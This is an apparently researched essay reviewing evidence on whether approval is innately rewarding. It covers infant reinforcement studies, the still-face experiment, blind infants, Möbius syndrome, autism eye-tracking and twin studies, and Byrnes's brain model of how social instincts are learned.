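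That argument is not convincing, because a smile could be a primary reward but a weaker one than a cartoon. That would explain why participants learned to choose the frowning woman for the sake of the cartoon, and why they learned more slowly when they had to give up a smile to see it. Three-year-olds have also seen so many smiles followed by pleasant events that their behaviour can't show how smiles first became rewarding.

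Hafen describes an experiment by Haugan and McIntire (1972) in which 24 infants got either baby food, a stroke on the skin or an imitation of their own voice each time they vocalised. All three groups vocalised more, but only the infants whose voices the adult imitated became significantly quieter when the responses stopped. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest theory of learned reward, in which attention becomes rewarding through its association with food, because food should then have worked at least as well as imitation. However, the infants may not have been hungry, and imitation might elicit sounds more effectively than food does.

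Myers's own experiments with infants aged 16 to 18 months point the other way. Three infants who got food only after making a particular sound all learned to make it reliably. Another three were praised for making the sound but got food whether or not they made it, and only one of them made it more often. Getting food regardless may have given the praised infants less reason to work for anything.

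Three kinds of study could provide better evidence. Researchers could test infants before and after a feed. If a smile is rewarding only because it predicts milk, infants should work harder for it when they are hungry, though a smile that predicts many comforts might be just as rewarding after a feed. Researchers could also regularly present a new expression or sound before comforting infants, and check whether it becomes as rewarding as a smile. Finally, they could compare communities. If smiles get their value from what follows them, they should be more rewarding for infants whose caregivers usually smile before feeding or holding them than for infants whose caregivers comfort them without smiling.

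Evolutionary arguments don't establish whether approval is a primary reward either. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* gives two good reasons early humans would have benefited from finding approval rewarding. Social feedback is fast and carries little risk, since a scolded child can learn to avoid a poisonous mushroom without eating it, and a good reputation was valuable to people with few possessions. But the paper proposes that people come to find approval rewarding through general learning mechanisms, which selection could then favour. Approval could therefore have been important throughout human evolution without being a primary reward.

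### Reward in adult brains

Researchers have also looked for social reward in the brain using the social incentive delay task, in which adults see a signal and press a button quickly to earn the sight of a smiling face. They compare brain activity in adults waiting for the face with that in people waiting to earn money. Kasprzyk and Timmermans (2019) report in *Gaze contingencies in joint attention as social reward that drives motor learning* that related work has found that joint attention, in which two people look at the same thing together, activates brain areas similar to those that money activates.

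Similar activity does not show that a social response can reward behaviour. Kasprzyk and Timmermans designed an experiment to test whether social interaction drives learning as money does, which they say is unclear. Participants look quickly to the left or right, and an on-screen character follows their gaze 80% of the time on one side and 20% on the other. If being followed is a reward, participants should get faster at looking to the side where it happens more often.

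Even if adults did learn in this way, that would not show that they were born finding such responses rewarding. People learn to value money, so if the same brain areas respond to money and to smiles, the value of smiles could also be learned. Studies of mothers looking at photographs of their babies have the same limitation, because a mother has to learn which baby is hers before her reward areas can respond more to its smile than to another baby's.

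## The still-face experiment: what infants do when a responsive face goes blank

In the still-face experiment, an adult withdraws friendly attention from an infant in the middle of a game, whereas in experiments on reward, researchers usually give the infant such attention and measure what she does more of. Edward Tronick and his colleagues presented the still-face experiment at a conference in 1975 and published it in 1978. It has since become one of the most common procedures in research on infants.

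An infant sits facing an adult, usually her mother, about a metre away. At first they play as they would at home. Then the mother stops moving and talking, looks at the infant with a neutral face, and doesn't touch or respond to her. Finally, the mother starts to play again, in a phase researchers call the reunion. Each phase lasted three minutes in the original study, according to Nagy, Pilling and colleagues (2017), in *Neonates’ responses to repeated exposure to a still face*, though two minutes is now more usual. In the version that Lumen Learning's *Lifespan Development* describes, the mother turns away to compose her face, then turns back and makes eye contact.

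Tronick, quoted by the Gottman Institute, describes an infant who "rapidly sobers and grows wary" in front of his expressionless mother. Infants typically look away, smile less and become upset, and some cry. Many are still upset after their mothers start playing again.

### How large and how common the effect is

In 2009 Judi Mesman, Marinus van IJzendoorn and Marian Bakermans-Kranenburg reviewed more than 80 studies and pooled their results. They confirmed that during the still face infants look at the adult less and show less pleasure and more distress, and that some of the change in mood lasts into the reunion. The effect appeared in boys and girls, in high-risk and low-risk families, and with longer and shorter phases.

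*Effects of Maternal Depression in the Still-Face Paradigm* (Graham, Blissett and colleagues, 2018) gives a better idea of the effect's size. It pooled seven studies of infants aged three to five months, some with depressed mothers and some without. The table shows the change in the share of time that infants of mothers without depression spent on each behaviour, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals. The paper labels these figures *d*, the usual symbol for a standardised effect size, but its method and the size of the numbers imply that they are differences in percentages.

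| | From play to still face | From play to reunion |
|---|---|---|
| Showing pleasure | −14.7 (−17.7 to −11.6) | −4.9 (−9.6 to −0.1) |
| Showing distress | +5.2 (+1.5 to +8.9) | +11.2 (+2.3 to +20.1) |
| Looking away | +15.6 (+4.9 to +26.3) | −0.1 (−1.1 to +0.9) |

By the reunion, infants were looking at their mothers about as much as they had at first, but they were more distressed.

These averages describe groups better than they describe individual babies. *Autonomic nervous system functioning assessed during the Still-Face Paradigm* (Jones-Mason, Alkon and colleagues, 2018) cites a 2013 study by Mesman's team in which only about half of the infants showed the standard effect. For distress and gaze, between 4% and 17% of infants changed as predicted both when the still face began and when it ended. *The effect of still-face paradigm on infant behavior*, which tested 123 Dutch and 63 Chinese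 four-month-olds, also found the expected pattern across all the phases in only a minority. Requiring the full pattern is a strict standard, because a baby who has started crying may not stop when her mother plays with her again.

However, the averages may leave out some of the most upset infants. In one experiment with two still-face phases, 26% of the infants had to stop after the first reunion.

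Jones-Mason and her co-workers looked for signs of stress in infants' heartbeats. The heart speeds up slightly with each breath in and slows with each breath out. The size of this swing, called respiratory sinus arrhythmia, reflects the activity of the vagus nerve, which slows the heart. The swing tends to shrink under stress. Across 14 studies, it shrank by 0.35 standard deviations during the still face and grew by 0.24 in the reunion. These are fairly small effects by the usual conventions.

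Infants from poor or high-risk families reacted to the still face about as much as middle-class infants did, but on average their heart measure did not recover in the reunion. This comparison included only three samples of such families.

The heart measure is an imperfect index of distress. In several samples, the swing did not shrink in about half of the infants, even though they seemed as upset as the others and their hearts beat faster. Movement also affects the heart, and upset babies move about. The physiological results therefore support the behavioural ones but add little independent evidence about what infants feel.

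### Which loss upsets infants

During the still face the mother keeps looking at her daughter, so the baby can't be upset by a loss of eye contact. But the mother's smiles, voice, movement and touch all stop at once, along with her responses to what the baby does. Researchers have varied the procedure to find out which of these losses matters.

Feldman and colleagues (2010) told some mothers to touch their infants during the still face and others not to. According to Jones-Mason and colleagues, the heart measure fell by 0.26 standard deviations in the touched infants and by 1.27 in the others, and it recovered in the reunion only in the touched infants. This difference may be exaggerated, because mothers don't touch their infants in the standard procedure either, and most studies have found much smaller drops than 1.27, though one study of 23 infants found a similarly large one. But a 1996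 study of depressed mothers also found that their touch made infants happier and more attentive during the still face.

Touch evidently helps, but these experiments don't show why. Stroking is pleasant in itself, and it can also be a response to the baby, because a mother who is free to touch her baby may stroke more when the baby fusses.

Strangers produce the effect too, so it doesn't depend on an infant's history with one particular person, though the partner makes some difference. In a 2001 study by Bazhenova and colleagues, infants played with an unfamiliar adult whose face then went blank, and the heart measure fell by about half a standard deviation and then fully recovered. Stewart and colleagues (2013) found a much smaller fall with strangers. With fathers, the Dutch and Chinese infants' displays of pleasure changed less from phase to phase than with mothers, and their distress increased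 from the still face to the reunion.

Having the adult freeze with a smile would test whether the missing smile matters, but she would still be silent and motionless. In 1985 Lynne Murray and Colwyn Trevarthen used a stricter method. Mother and infant played over closed-circuit television, each seeing the other live. The researchers then showed the infant a recording of her mother from earlier in the session. The mother smiled, talked and moved as much as before, but she was responding to what the infant had done earlier rather than to what the infant was doing now.

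Nagy and colleagues report that replays of this kind confused and upset infants aged 6 to 12 weeks, who were happy to play again once the live picture returned. The review *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* reports that by four months infants respond to a replay much as they do to a still face, but that only some studies have found this in younger infants.

If infants do react this way, they notice whether a person's friendliness fits what they are doing, and a friendly face and voice alone are not enough for them.

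The most obvious alternative explanation is boredom, since an infant watching a replay has already seen the same performance. Her renewed interest in the live picture doesn't rule this out, because the live picture is new. Boredom doesn't explain distress well, but it could explain some of the looking away. Researchers could avoid this problem by replaying a session the infant had not seen.

### Why a blank face is upsetting

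The still face may upset infants because it takes away things they enjoy, including having an effect on somebody. The replay experiments count against explaining the distress by the loss of smiles and voice alone, since a replay keeps both. But a replay takes away the infant's effect on the other person as completely as a still face does. Infants also get upset when they can no longer move a mobile by kicking. Loss of reward therefore remains a good explanation if the reward includes control, but it then gives no special role to faces.

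Tronick's team originally proposed that the mother violates her infant's expectations. In 1978 they described infants as caught between "contradictory messages", because the mother invites play with her position and gaze but withdraws the invitation with her blank face. This explanation fits the replay results, and it can be extended to strangers if infants expect people in general to respond.

However, a broken expectation is not usually upsetting. Psychologists usually expect a surprised infant to look longer, but infants look away from a still face. In 1982 Stoller and Field found that infants' hearts first slowed when the face went still, which usually indicates attention, but had sped up by the seventh second. This suggests that surprise may be only the start of the reaction. To explain the distress, the expectation account must also assume that the infant wanted the response she expected,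 which makes the account hard to distinguish from one based on loss of reward.

If infants learn what to expect from their own mothers, those whose mothers are depressed, and often less responsive, should find a still face less upsetting. Graham and colleagues found no significant difference between infants of depressed and non-depressed mothers in how they changed from phase to phase. They concluded that both groups found the still face equally distressing, but their data are too imprecise to establish this. Distress rose by about 5 percentage points on average, while the confidence interval for the difference between the groups ran from −12 to +14. The analysis also lacked four eligible studies because their data were lost or the researchers did not provide them.

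Graham's team found that infants of depressed mothers showed more pleasure during the still face, and suggested that the infants were trying to win their mother's attention or calm themselves. The difference was about one percentage point, or little more than a second in a two-minute phase. Mesman's team had found that infants of more sensitive mothers also showed more pleasure during the still face. Trying to win the mother's attention could explain that result too, and an explanation that fits extra smiling in infants of both less and more responsive mothers is hard to test.

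Tronick later emphasized regulation more. In his "mutual regulation model", parent and infant together keep the infant's arousal at a level she can cope with, and during the still face she has to manage alone. This would explain why touch helps. The model also fits studies in which infants of more responsive mothers calmed down better in the reunion, although Moore and colleagues (2009) found that the heart measure was lower then for infants of the most sensitive mothers.

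The model explains recovery more convincingly than it explains what upsets infants to begin with. Play is exciting, and a silent, motionless adult provides much less stimulation, so it isn't obvious why an infant should need more help at that moment. Something about the blank face has to be stressful, and the model relies on one of the other explanations to identify it.

The remaining possibility is that infants are born expecting other people to respond to them. Jones-Mason and her colleagues consider this partly because strangers produce much the same effect as parents. But a six-month-old has met many people who respond to her, so she could have learned to expect strangers to respond too. An innate expectation would be much more plausible if newborns showed the effect.

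### Newborns and the still face

In 2008 Emese Nagy reported that newborns respond to the still face. She tested babies between 3 and 96 hours old, with an experimenter in place of the mother. During the still face, the babies looked at the experimenter less, made more distressed faces and cried more, and this continued after the experimenter began responding again. Another 33 newborns had an equally long interaction without a still face, and their behaviour did not change in these ways.

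Two other teams had different results. Bertin and Striano found no still-face effect in 18 newborns, but did find it at six weeks. Bigelow and Power followed 80 mothers and infants, 28 of whom had extra skin-to-skin contact. They found the effect at one month in the infants with extra contact, but not until three months in the others.

Nagy and her co-workers reasonably reply that both studies used a still face of only one minute, which may be too short for a newborn to react. Both studies also measured smiling, which could hardly have decreased because newborns rarely smile when awake. When Nagy's group looked again at Bigelow and Power's figures, they found that one-week-olds had looked at their mothers less during the still face.

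In 2017 they published a larger experiment with 84 babies, the youngest two hours old. They tested each baby twice, usually about a day apart. In the first session the babies looked at the experimenter 6.7 times a minute during play, 5.4 times during the still face and 4.9 times in the reunion. Average crying time rose from 0.4 seconds to 6.7 and then to 8.0. The second session was similar, except that looking recovered in the reunion, from 5.1 times a minute to 6.3. The researchers suggest that the babies may have learned from the first session that the experimenter would start responding again.

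This study had no comparison group of babies whose interaction was uninterrupted. In the first session, the babies looked less and cried more from one phase to the next, even when the experimenter became friendly again, but tired babies would do the same. Tiredness is a weaker explanation for the recovery of looking in the second session, but the babies were also a day or more older by then. To show that the babies had learned something, the researchers would have needed to test other babies of that age for the first time.

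The coders may have known which phase they were watching. They could not see the experimenter, but they were coding audible crying, so presumably they could hear whether she was talking.

A more fundamental problem is that the experimenter stopped moving and speaking as well as responding. Newborns may look less at a still, silent face because it is less interesting, and may become fussy when there is little to watch or listen to. The comparison group in the 2008 study can't rule this out, because the adult kept moving and talking to those babies throughout. Researchers would need something like the replay experiment, in which the face stays lively, to find out whether newborns notice that a partner has stopped responding to them.

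Newborns probably react when an adult suddenly goes blank, at least if the blank phase is long enough. The evidence comes mainly from one research group. It shows only that newborns react to some part of the change, and is weak evidence that they were expecting a response.

### Two months of practice

The effect is reliable from about two months, and most studies test infants at around six months. By two months, a baby has spent weeks with people who answer her sounds and movements. *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* describes a study that followed mothers and infants through the first three months and measured how often each answered the other's sounds within a second. Mothers who answered more often at one month had infants who answered more often at two months, but an infant's responsiveness did not predict her mother's later responsiveness. This suggests that infants partly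 learn conversational give-and-take from their mothers, though a correlation can't prove it.

Bigelow and Power's results also suggest that experience matters, because the effect appeared two months earlier in infants who had more skin-to-skin contact. An inborn expectation alone would not explain this difference, unless contact speeds up development more generally.

Even this kind of learning needs a mechanism that detects contingency. That mechanism might well be hardwired, but the still-face and replay experiments don't show that it is specialised for people, and it could work equally well on a crib mobile. To test this, researchers could let infants control an object as entertaining as a responsive face for a few minutes, stop it from responding, and compare their distress with that of infants facing a still face.

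A detector for responsiveness would also not distinguish kind responses from unkind ones. A mother who frowned every time her baby made a sound would be as responsive as one who smiled every time. Still-face experiments almost always begin with friendly play, so they can't show whether a baby would be equally upset if a responsive but angry partner went blank.

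## What happens when a cue is missing

If the wish for approval depends on a single cue, such as the sight of a smile, then a child who never received that cue should grow up caring little whether other people are pleased with her. The experiments on monkeys raised without faces did not test this, because the researchers measured where the monkeys looked rather than what they wanted. But some children miss a cue because of their own or a parent's disability.

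Studies of these children usually record whether a child smiles and joins in with others or, later in life, whether she is lonely or anxious. They rarely measure the wish for approval itself. If a child without the cue evidently wants to be liked, the cue isn't necessary. A child who doesn't seem to want this is weaker evidence that the cue is necessary, because some other effect of her condition might be the reason.

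### Blind infants and blind parents

A baby born without sight never sees a face, a look or a smile. Selma Fraiberg observed such babies while running a programme to help them and their families. According to the review *The role of visual experience in the production of emotional facial expressions*, blind babies smile at a parent's voice from the fourth week, when sighted babies also smile readily at voices.

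The two groups then diverge. At six months, a sighted infant smiles almost automatically at a familiar face. The blind infants Fraiberg studied still smiled irregularly at that age, and only at their mother's voice or at touch and movement, such as tickling or bouncing on a knee. She also found that they had a narrower range of expressions, with no equivalent of the looks parents call "quizzical" or "coy".

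Another review, *A Systematic Review of the Literature on Parenting of Young Children*, covers families of children with visual impairments and dates the blind infant's social smile to four months, but it too relies partly on Fraiberg. The reviews may define the social smile differently, since a four-week-old who smiles at a voice may not be taking part in an exchange. Even after four months, blind infants' social smiles are infrequent and mostly come in response to somebody else.

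The same review reports that in the early weeks, a blind baby who loses contact with her mother's hand briefly reaches for it. This may be closer to evidence of reward than a smile is, because she is acting to regain contact. From about three months, blind infants and their parents take turns making sounds and movements, much as sighted infants and their parents do.

These observations come from few children, and Fraiberg was advising the parents of the infants she watched, so other blind infants may do less well. An Italian study, *Children’s total blindness as a risk factor for early parent-child relationships*, found that totally and partially blind children signalled engagement with a parent equally often, although the partially blind children turned towards the parent's face more. Partial sight therefore seems to make little difference to engagement, but this comparison can't show how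 either group differs from sighted children. The researchers leave open whether touch and sound can fully replace mutual gaze.

Sighted infants of blind parents can see faces and smiles, but their parents can't meet their eyes or answer a silent smile. *Development of Adaptive Communication Skills in Infants of Blind Parents* describes a study of five such infants, who communicated with their parents about as much as other infants did, but vocalised more and tended to look at their parents less. Five infants are too few to establish much, but the results fit the idea that infants favour the signals their parents respond to.

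### People who cannot smile back

People with Möbius syndrome can see a smile but cannot return it, because two of the nerves that run from the brain to the face and eyes do not develop properly. This usually leaves both sides of the face paralysed and the eyes unable to turn sideways. The syndrome affects 2 to 20 births in a million.

Möbius syndrome therefore tests whether a child needs to exchange smiles, not whether she needs to receive them. A baby with the syndrome can feel pleasure while her mother smiles, but she can't prompt her mother to smile by smiling herself, so she misses the shared smiles that may teach other infants what a smile means.

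The evidence on how well people with the syndrome recognise expressions is mixed. *Children with facial paralysis due to Moebius syndrome exhibit reduced autonomic modulation* compared 13 affected children, aged about nine, with 16 others. While watching changing expressions, the affected children showed smaller responses in facial temperature and in the breathing-related variation in heart rate. They were also slightly worse at naming the emotions. The researchers conclude that being unable to make an expression alters how a person processes it. But *Autonomic Responses to Emotional Stimuli in Children Affected by Facial Palsy* calls earlier results inconsistent. One study with many adult patients found no deficit, though it assessed their performance only indirectly. Restricted eye movements might also change how people with the syndrome look at faces, independently of their facial paralysis.

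People with the syndrome still seem to want approval. *Training in Compensatory Strategies Enhances Rapport* summarises a study by Bogart and Matsumoto, in which 37 Americans with the syndrome were no more depressed or anxious than 37 people without it, although they had lower social competence. A smaller study by Briegel found more inhibition, less satisfaction with life, and stronger feelings of inadequacy and inferiority. These feelings would be hard to explain if people with the syndrome didn't care what others thought of them. Their social difficulties more likely arise because other people can't see what they feel, which is the main cause according to *Testing EEG functional connectivity between sensorimotor and face processing visual regions*.

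### Children with almost no cortex

In hydranencephaly, fluid replaces most or all of the cerebral hemispheres in the womb. Most affected children die before birth, and *Hydranencephaly* reports that survivors usually have impaired vision, stiff limbs and delayed development. The condition removes much of the brain rather than a particular cue, so it is mainly useful for studying how much social responsiveness depends on the cortex.

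The neuroscientist Björn Merker argued in 2007 that these children are conscious. *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* quotes his account of the evidence. He joined an internet group for parents and carers, read more than 26,000 messages and saved about 1,200 that he found informative. He also spent a week with five of the families, whose children were between ten months and five years old, and filmed four hours of video. His impression matched an earlier report by Shewmon and colleagues on four children, all of whom responded to their surroundings. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* describes a separate argument by Smith, based on the claim that such children show different emotional reactions to their main caregiver and to strangers.

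If that claim is right, a child can learn to respond to a familiar person with very little cortex. Since most of the children see poorly, they probably rely on voice, touch or smell. But parents may see recognition where there is none, and Merker chose which messages to keep. *A rare variation of hydranencephaly* notes that some cortex at the back of the brain can survive. And a child who brightens when her mother comes near may not know whether her mother is pleased with her.

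### Autism and looking at eyes

Many autistic people make little eye contact, but researchers disagree about nearly every part of the argument that autism fits the prediction, in which a child who misses a cue never develops the wish for approval. The argument also assumes that autistic people lack interest in other people.

*Attention to eyes is present but in decline in 2–6-month-old infants* (Jones and Klin, 2013) reports on 110 infants, 59 of whom had an autistic brother or sister. The infants watched videos of a caregiver at ten ages between two months and two years, while a camera tracked their eyes. The main analysis compared 11 boys who were later diagnosed with autism with 25 typically developing boys. Between two and six months, the share of time spent looking at the caregiver's eyes rose by 3.6 percentage points a month in the typically developing boys and fell by 4.8 points a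 month in the boys later diagnosed. By two, the autistic boys looked at eyes about half as much as the typically developing boys did.

Jones and Klin had expected a difference from birth, but at two months the groups looked at eyes about equally. They suggest the reflex that first turns infants towards eyes was intact. If so, this inborn bias is not enough to keep a child looking at eyes, and something that normally takes over from it in the second or third month had developed differently.

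Eleven boys are a small sample, and eye tracking is difficult in two-month-olds, especially when the target is as small as the eyes. Jones and Klin tested their result on six more boys, only two of whom had a confirmed diagnosis. They also found that, over the full two years of data, boys whose looking declined more steeply had more severe social difficulties (a correlation of −0.75), but measurements from the first six months alone did not show this reliably.

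Later research is less consistent. *Infant responses to direct gaze and associations to autism* (Rudling, Nyström and colleagues, 2023) followed 169 infants, 35 of whom were later diagnosed with autism. At 10, 14 and 18 months, an adult played with a toy in front of each infant and looked up every few seconds. Infants in every group tended to look back at her, and those later diagnosed did not reliably differ in how much or how quickly they did so. This counts against the idea that autistic infants fail to notice when somebody looks at them. It doesn't refute Jones and Klin, because the experiment measured looking at the whole face and began several months after the decline they described.

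Recent reviews also disagree about how early attention to faces is reduced in autism. *Eye-Tracking as a Screening Tool in the Early Diagnosis of Autism* finds reduced attention to faces and gaze at all ages, whereas *Early Warning Signs of Autism* describes a study in which looking at faces and social smiling were similar to other infants' at six months and declined afterwards. The adult's behaviour may explain some of the disagreement. *A Developmental Social Neuroscience Perspective on Infant Autism Interventions* reports that infants who later received a diagnosis looked less at faces mainly when the adult spoke or tickled them. The gap was smaller when she sang or played with a toy. Toddlers looked more when the interaction was predictable. An infant who looks away from an unpredictable face may be overwhelmed rather than uninterested.

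### What the twin studies show

In *Infant viewing of social scenes is under genetic control*, Constantino, Kennon-McGill and colleagues (2017) tracked the eyes of toddlers aged about 21 months as they watched people interact. The time spent looking at eyes correlated at 0.91 in 41 pairs of identical twins and at 0.35 in 42 pairs of same-sex fraternal twins. In unrelated children paired by age and sex, the correlation was not reliably different from zero. Identical twins also tended to start moving their eyes within a sixtieth of a second of each other. The 88 autistic toddlers differed from the others most in how much they looked at eyes and mouths.

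This is strong evidence that genes affect how much a toddler looks at eyes, but not that she has an innate eye detector. Heritability concerns differences between children. If all children had to learn that eyes are interesting, and genes affected only how easily each child became overwhelmed, identical twins would still look at eyes to a similar extent. Constantino and colleagues found that identical twins matched closely even when they watched different videos. They take this to mean that genes influence how actively a child seeks social information, more than how she reacts to particular features on the screen.

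Genes may matter less in younger infants, for whom heritability estimates are lower. *The developing visual system* cites a study of five-month-olds that put the heritability of preferring eyes at 57%, compared with roughly 90% in the toddlers. Some heritable aspects of infants' gaze are not specific to people. Siqueiros‐Sanchez, Bussu and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic and environmental contributions to individual differences in visual attention*, tested 450 twins aged five to six months and found that the basic speed of their eye movements was highly heritable. Parents reported more autistic traits at age two in infants who had been quicker in one condition.

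Medical Xpress (2017) quotes Jones as saying that some infants who tend not to look at eyes and faces develop without social disability. Only a small percentage of the healthy children were like this, and the researchers had yet to explain why, but these children evidently developed socially without relying much on eye contact.

### Whether autistic people want less from others

In 2012 Chevallier and colleagues set out the social motivation theory of autism, which holds that autistic people find social contact less rewarding from early in life, so they attend to it less and get less practice at understanding others. *Social ‘wanting’ dysfunction in autism* says that, on this theory, autism is an extreme case of reduced social interest. Even if the theory is right, it doesn't support the prediction about anchors, which is that a child who misses the cue never develops the wish. In the theory,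 the child misses the cue because she already wants it less.

Brain scans give the theory partial support. Unruh and Mosconi (2026), in *Reward processing differences in autism*, summarise a meta-analysis in which autistic people had less activity than others in the striatum, a region central to reward, while they waited for a social reward, but more while they looked at it. A general lack of interest would not predict the second result, though Unruh and Mosconi caution that extra activity in other regions, such as the amygdala, might reflect anxiety. Autistic people also respond differently to non-social rewards, and often respond more strongly to objects that interest them.

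Autistic people's response to a face may depend on whose face it is. Unruh and Mosconi think the best evidence for the theory is a study in which familiar faces produced less activity than usual in a part of autistic people's prefrontal cortex that responds to reward. But *Reward responsiveness in autism and autistic traits* cites other work in which autistic people responded typically to familiar faces and atypically only to strangers. Most experiments use a photograph of a smiling stranger, and few people would have much reason to want that stranger's approval.

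Autistic people's own accounts are harder to reconcile with the theory. Jaswal and Akhtar (2018), in *Being versus appearing socially uninterested*, argue that researchers have mistaken unusual behaviour, including low eye contact, for a lack of social interest, when many autistic people say they are interested. The blog post *Social motivation in autism* criticises their paper but accepts that many autistic people find eye contact aversive. Unruh and Mosconi report that autistic adolescents and adults rate their social interest lower on average, but that many rate it high and some are very lonely, which is hard to explain if they don't want company.

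These accounts come only from people able to give them, and wanting company is not quite the same as wanting approval. But they are good evidence against treating autism as a general lack of social interest. They also suggest that a person can avoid eye contact and still want to be close to others, though she may have looked at eyes normally in her first months.

### Why substitution does not reveal the innate cue

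The clearest evidence comes from blind infants, who smile at their parents and take turns with them, so these early steps can't depend on visual cues. The most plausible explanation is that several cues overlap in function, and that voice and touch can replace sight, though more slowly and less completely.

The cases don't show that every cue is replaceable. Blind infants still hear and feel their parents, people with Möbius syndrome can also see theirs, and in nearly all the cases somebody responds to what the child does. Touch, the voice or this contingent response could therefore still be indispensable. A child who could neither see nor hear would be a stricter test of touch and the voice, but somebody would normally still respond to her movements.

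The cues that stand in for sight are not necessarily innate, because caregivers adapt. Mothers of blind infants learn to respond to small body movements. Blind parents call their child's name when the room goes quiet, and use touch and speech where other parents would use a glance. A blind baby who smiles at her mother's voice may have learned to do so, since parents who express affection through sound and touch give her many chances to learn what those cues mean. Her success is therefore partly evidence of how flexible parents are.

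## How innate detectors could train a learned sense of approval

A sense of approval could start from several detectors, for faces, voices and touch, that all help to train one learned judgement. It doesn't have to start from the sight of a face, since blind infants smile at voices and take turns with their parents. Steven Byrnes of the Astera Institute sketches how this might work in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026). He first published the model in 2024 and revised it substantially in May 2026.

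Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum and amygdala, starts with no knowledge and builds its concepts from experience. Genes specify the Steering Subsystem, which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem and contains the innate reactions and primary rewards. The symbol grounding problem is how concepts in the Learning Subsystem come to trigger reactions in the Steering Subsystem.

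He is less confident about the later parts of the model. He calls the division of the brain, the innate detectors and the predictors they train "rock-solid". He feels "pretty good" about the parts that control attention and read other people's feelings. He considers the circuit that would make people want approval much more speculative, and "oversimplified at best". The dispute over newborns and faces suggests that "rock-solid" is too strong.

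### Detectors of people

The Steering Subsystem can't interpret the cortex's concepts, so it needs its own sensory processing. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes the superior colliculus as a separate, mostly innate visual system that does this processing. Byrnes expects such detectors to be crude. A spider detector that responds to simple shapes and movements would also fire at a centipede, and would miss an odd-looking spider that sat still.

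He thinks almost all animals have detectors for their own species, because almost all of them mate, fight and care for their young in ways they don't have to learn. That is a good argument that some of these detectors exist, but it doesn't show which cues the human ones use. CONSPEC, the mechanism that may turn newborns' eyes towards faces, could be one of these detectors if it also sends a signal to the rest of the brain.

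In the model, any of these detectors can trigger what Byrnes calls the "social attention reflex". This reflex is fast and involuntary, like a startle. It turns attention towards the other person and, for a fraction of a second, away from one's own bodily feelings. Byrnes called it the "thinking of a conspecific" flag until April 2026, when he changed the name to better describe this kind of reaction.

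### How a predictor learns

Someone who is afraid of spiders gets nervous when a friend tells her there is one behind her. No innate detector could respond to the friend's sentence. Byrnes explains her reaction with a short-term predictor, a learned component that takes in the current thought and predicts an innate reaction. Whenever the innate reaction occurs, the predictor treats it as the correct answer and adjusts. After enough encounters with spiders, the thought of one is enough to make her nervous.

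Byrnes describes this in words and diagrams, but a simple error-correcting rule captures the idea:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × attention gate × (detector signal − old estimate)

The learning rate determines how much one experience changes the estimate. The attention gate is 1 when the predictor can learn and 0 when it can't.

The important predictor for approval is what Byrnes, in May 2026, named an "interoceptive concept finder" (interoception is the sensing of one's own body). It finds which of a child's learned concepts go with her own innate signal of pleasure, and its gate opens only while she is attending to how she feels. The following example uses invented numbers and a learning rate of 0.5. The detector signal is 1 when the child feels pleasure and 0 when she doesn't, and the estimate is how much pleasure the concept "happy" implies.

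| Step | What happens | Gate | Signal | Calculation | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Her father tickles her, and she notices how good it feels | 1 | 1 | 0 + 0.5 × 1 × (1 − 0) | 0.5 |
| 2 | She eats a banana and again notices the pleasure | 1 | 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) | 0.75 |
| 3 | Feeling nothing much herself, she sees that her mother is happy | 0 | 0 | 0.75 + 0.5 × 0 × (0 − 0.75) | 0.75 |

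The third step shows why the gate is needed. The concept "happy" is active because of her mother, but the child's own signal is 0. If the gate had been open, the estimate would have fallen to 0.375. Other people are often happy when she isn't, so repeated experiences like this would leave the predictor with only a weak link between "happy" and pleasure. In a similar example from Byrnes, someone reading about a character in a rage may feel mildly angry or not angry at all, so her own state at that moment is a poor guide to what "rage" means.

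### Reading someone else's feelings

The predictor still produces an output when its gate is closed, and Byrnes's solution to the symbol grounding problem depends on this. Suppose the child's grandmother comes in smiling. A detector fires and triggers the social attention reflex, which shifts the child's attention from her own feelings to her grandmother. Her concepts of feelings no longer have to match her own state, so they match her grandmother's instead. The smile activates the concept "happy", and the predictor outputs 0.75.

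The output looks the same as if the child herself were happy. But a second gate, which opens only during the reflex, passes it to a part of the Steering Subsystem that processes it as information about someone else. The brain can then react to another person's pleasure even though no gene specifies what a pleased person looks like.

Byrnes calls this a "transient empathetic simulation", but concedes that the name may be too grand. The child only needs to have learned to associate "happy" with her grandmother looking like that. She doesn't have to take her grandmother's perspective or share her happiness.

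The model therefore needs no innate smile detector. In a reply to a reader of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes says people learn to connect smiling with pleasure from experience, for instance by noticing that they smile when they feel good. He doubts that humans evolved direct responses to particular expressions, partly because blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. His view fits the evidence that infants learn to recognise smiles. People with Möbius syndrome can't notice themselves smiling, but could learn the connection from the smiles they see while enjoying themselves.

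If Byrnes is right, a child's concept of "pleased" is based on her own pleasure. Her innate detectors of people determine when her brain applies that concept to someone else.

The model also implies that social instincts can respond directly only to what other people seem to feel, not to what they see or believe. The Steering Subsystem has its own signals for pleasure, pain and arousal, so it can use predictions of them. It has no signal for a saxophone, so it could not use the information that somebody is looking at one. Approval fits this restriction because it is a feeling, but the Steering Subsystem could not respond directly to what the approval is about.

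### From "she is pleased" to "she is pleased with me"

Another person's pleasure is not always welcome. In the model, a setting that runs from friend to enemy determines whether it produces a positive or a negative reward. Another factor, a brief jump in bodily arousal, reflects how important the encounter seems and makes the reward larger or smaller. Byrnes gives no equation for this, but a simplified version would be:

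reward = friend-or-enemy setting × importance × apparent pleasure

With invented values of +1 for a friend, 0.4 for importance and 0.75 for apparent pleasure, the reward is +0.3. For an enemy, set at −1, the same smile gives −0.3. Byrnes leaves most of the friend-or-enemy calculation to other instincts. He suggests that a person's setting may shift towards "friend" when good things happen around them, as when somebody feeds a hungry child.

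Importance explains why some people's approval matters more. Byrnes used to think that people want approval from those they admire. He now thinks they want it from anyone whose reactions seem to have high stakes, such as a boss they only mildly like. He says that his nine-year-old son badly wanted to impress his parents but hardly cared about impressing a four-year-old visitor who idolised him. The anecdote fits either theory, since a nine-year-old presumably also admires his parents more than he admires a four-year-old.

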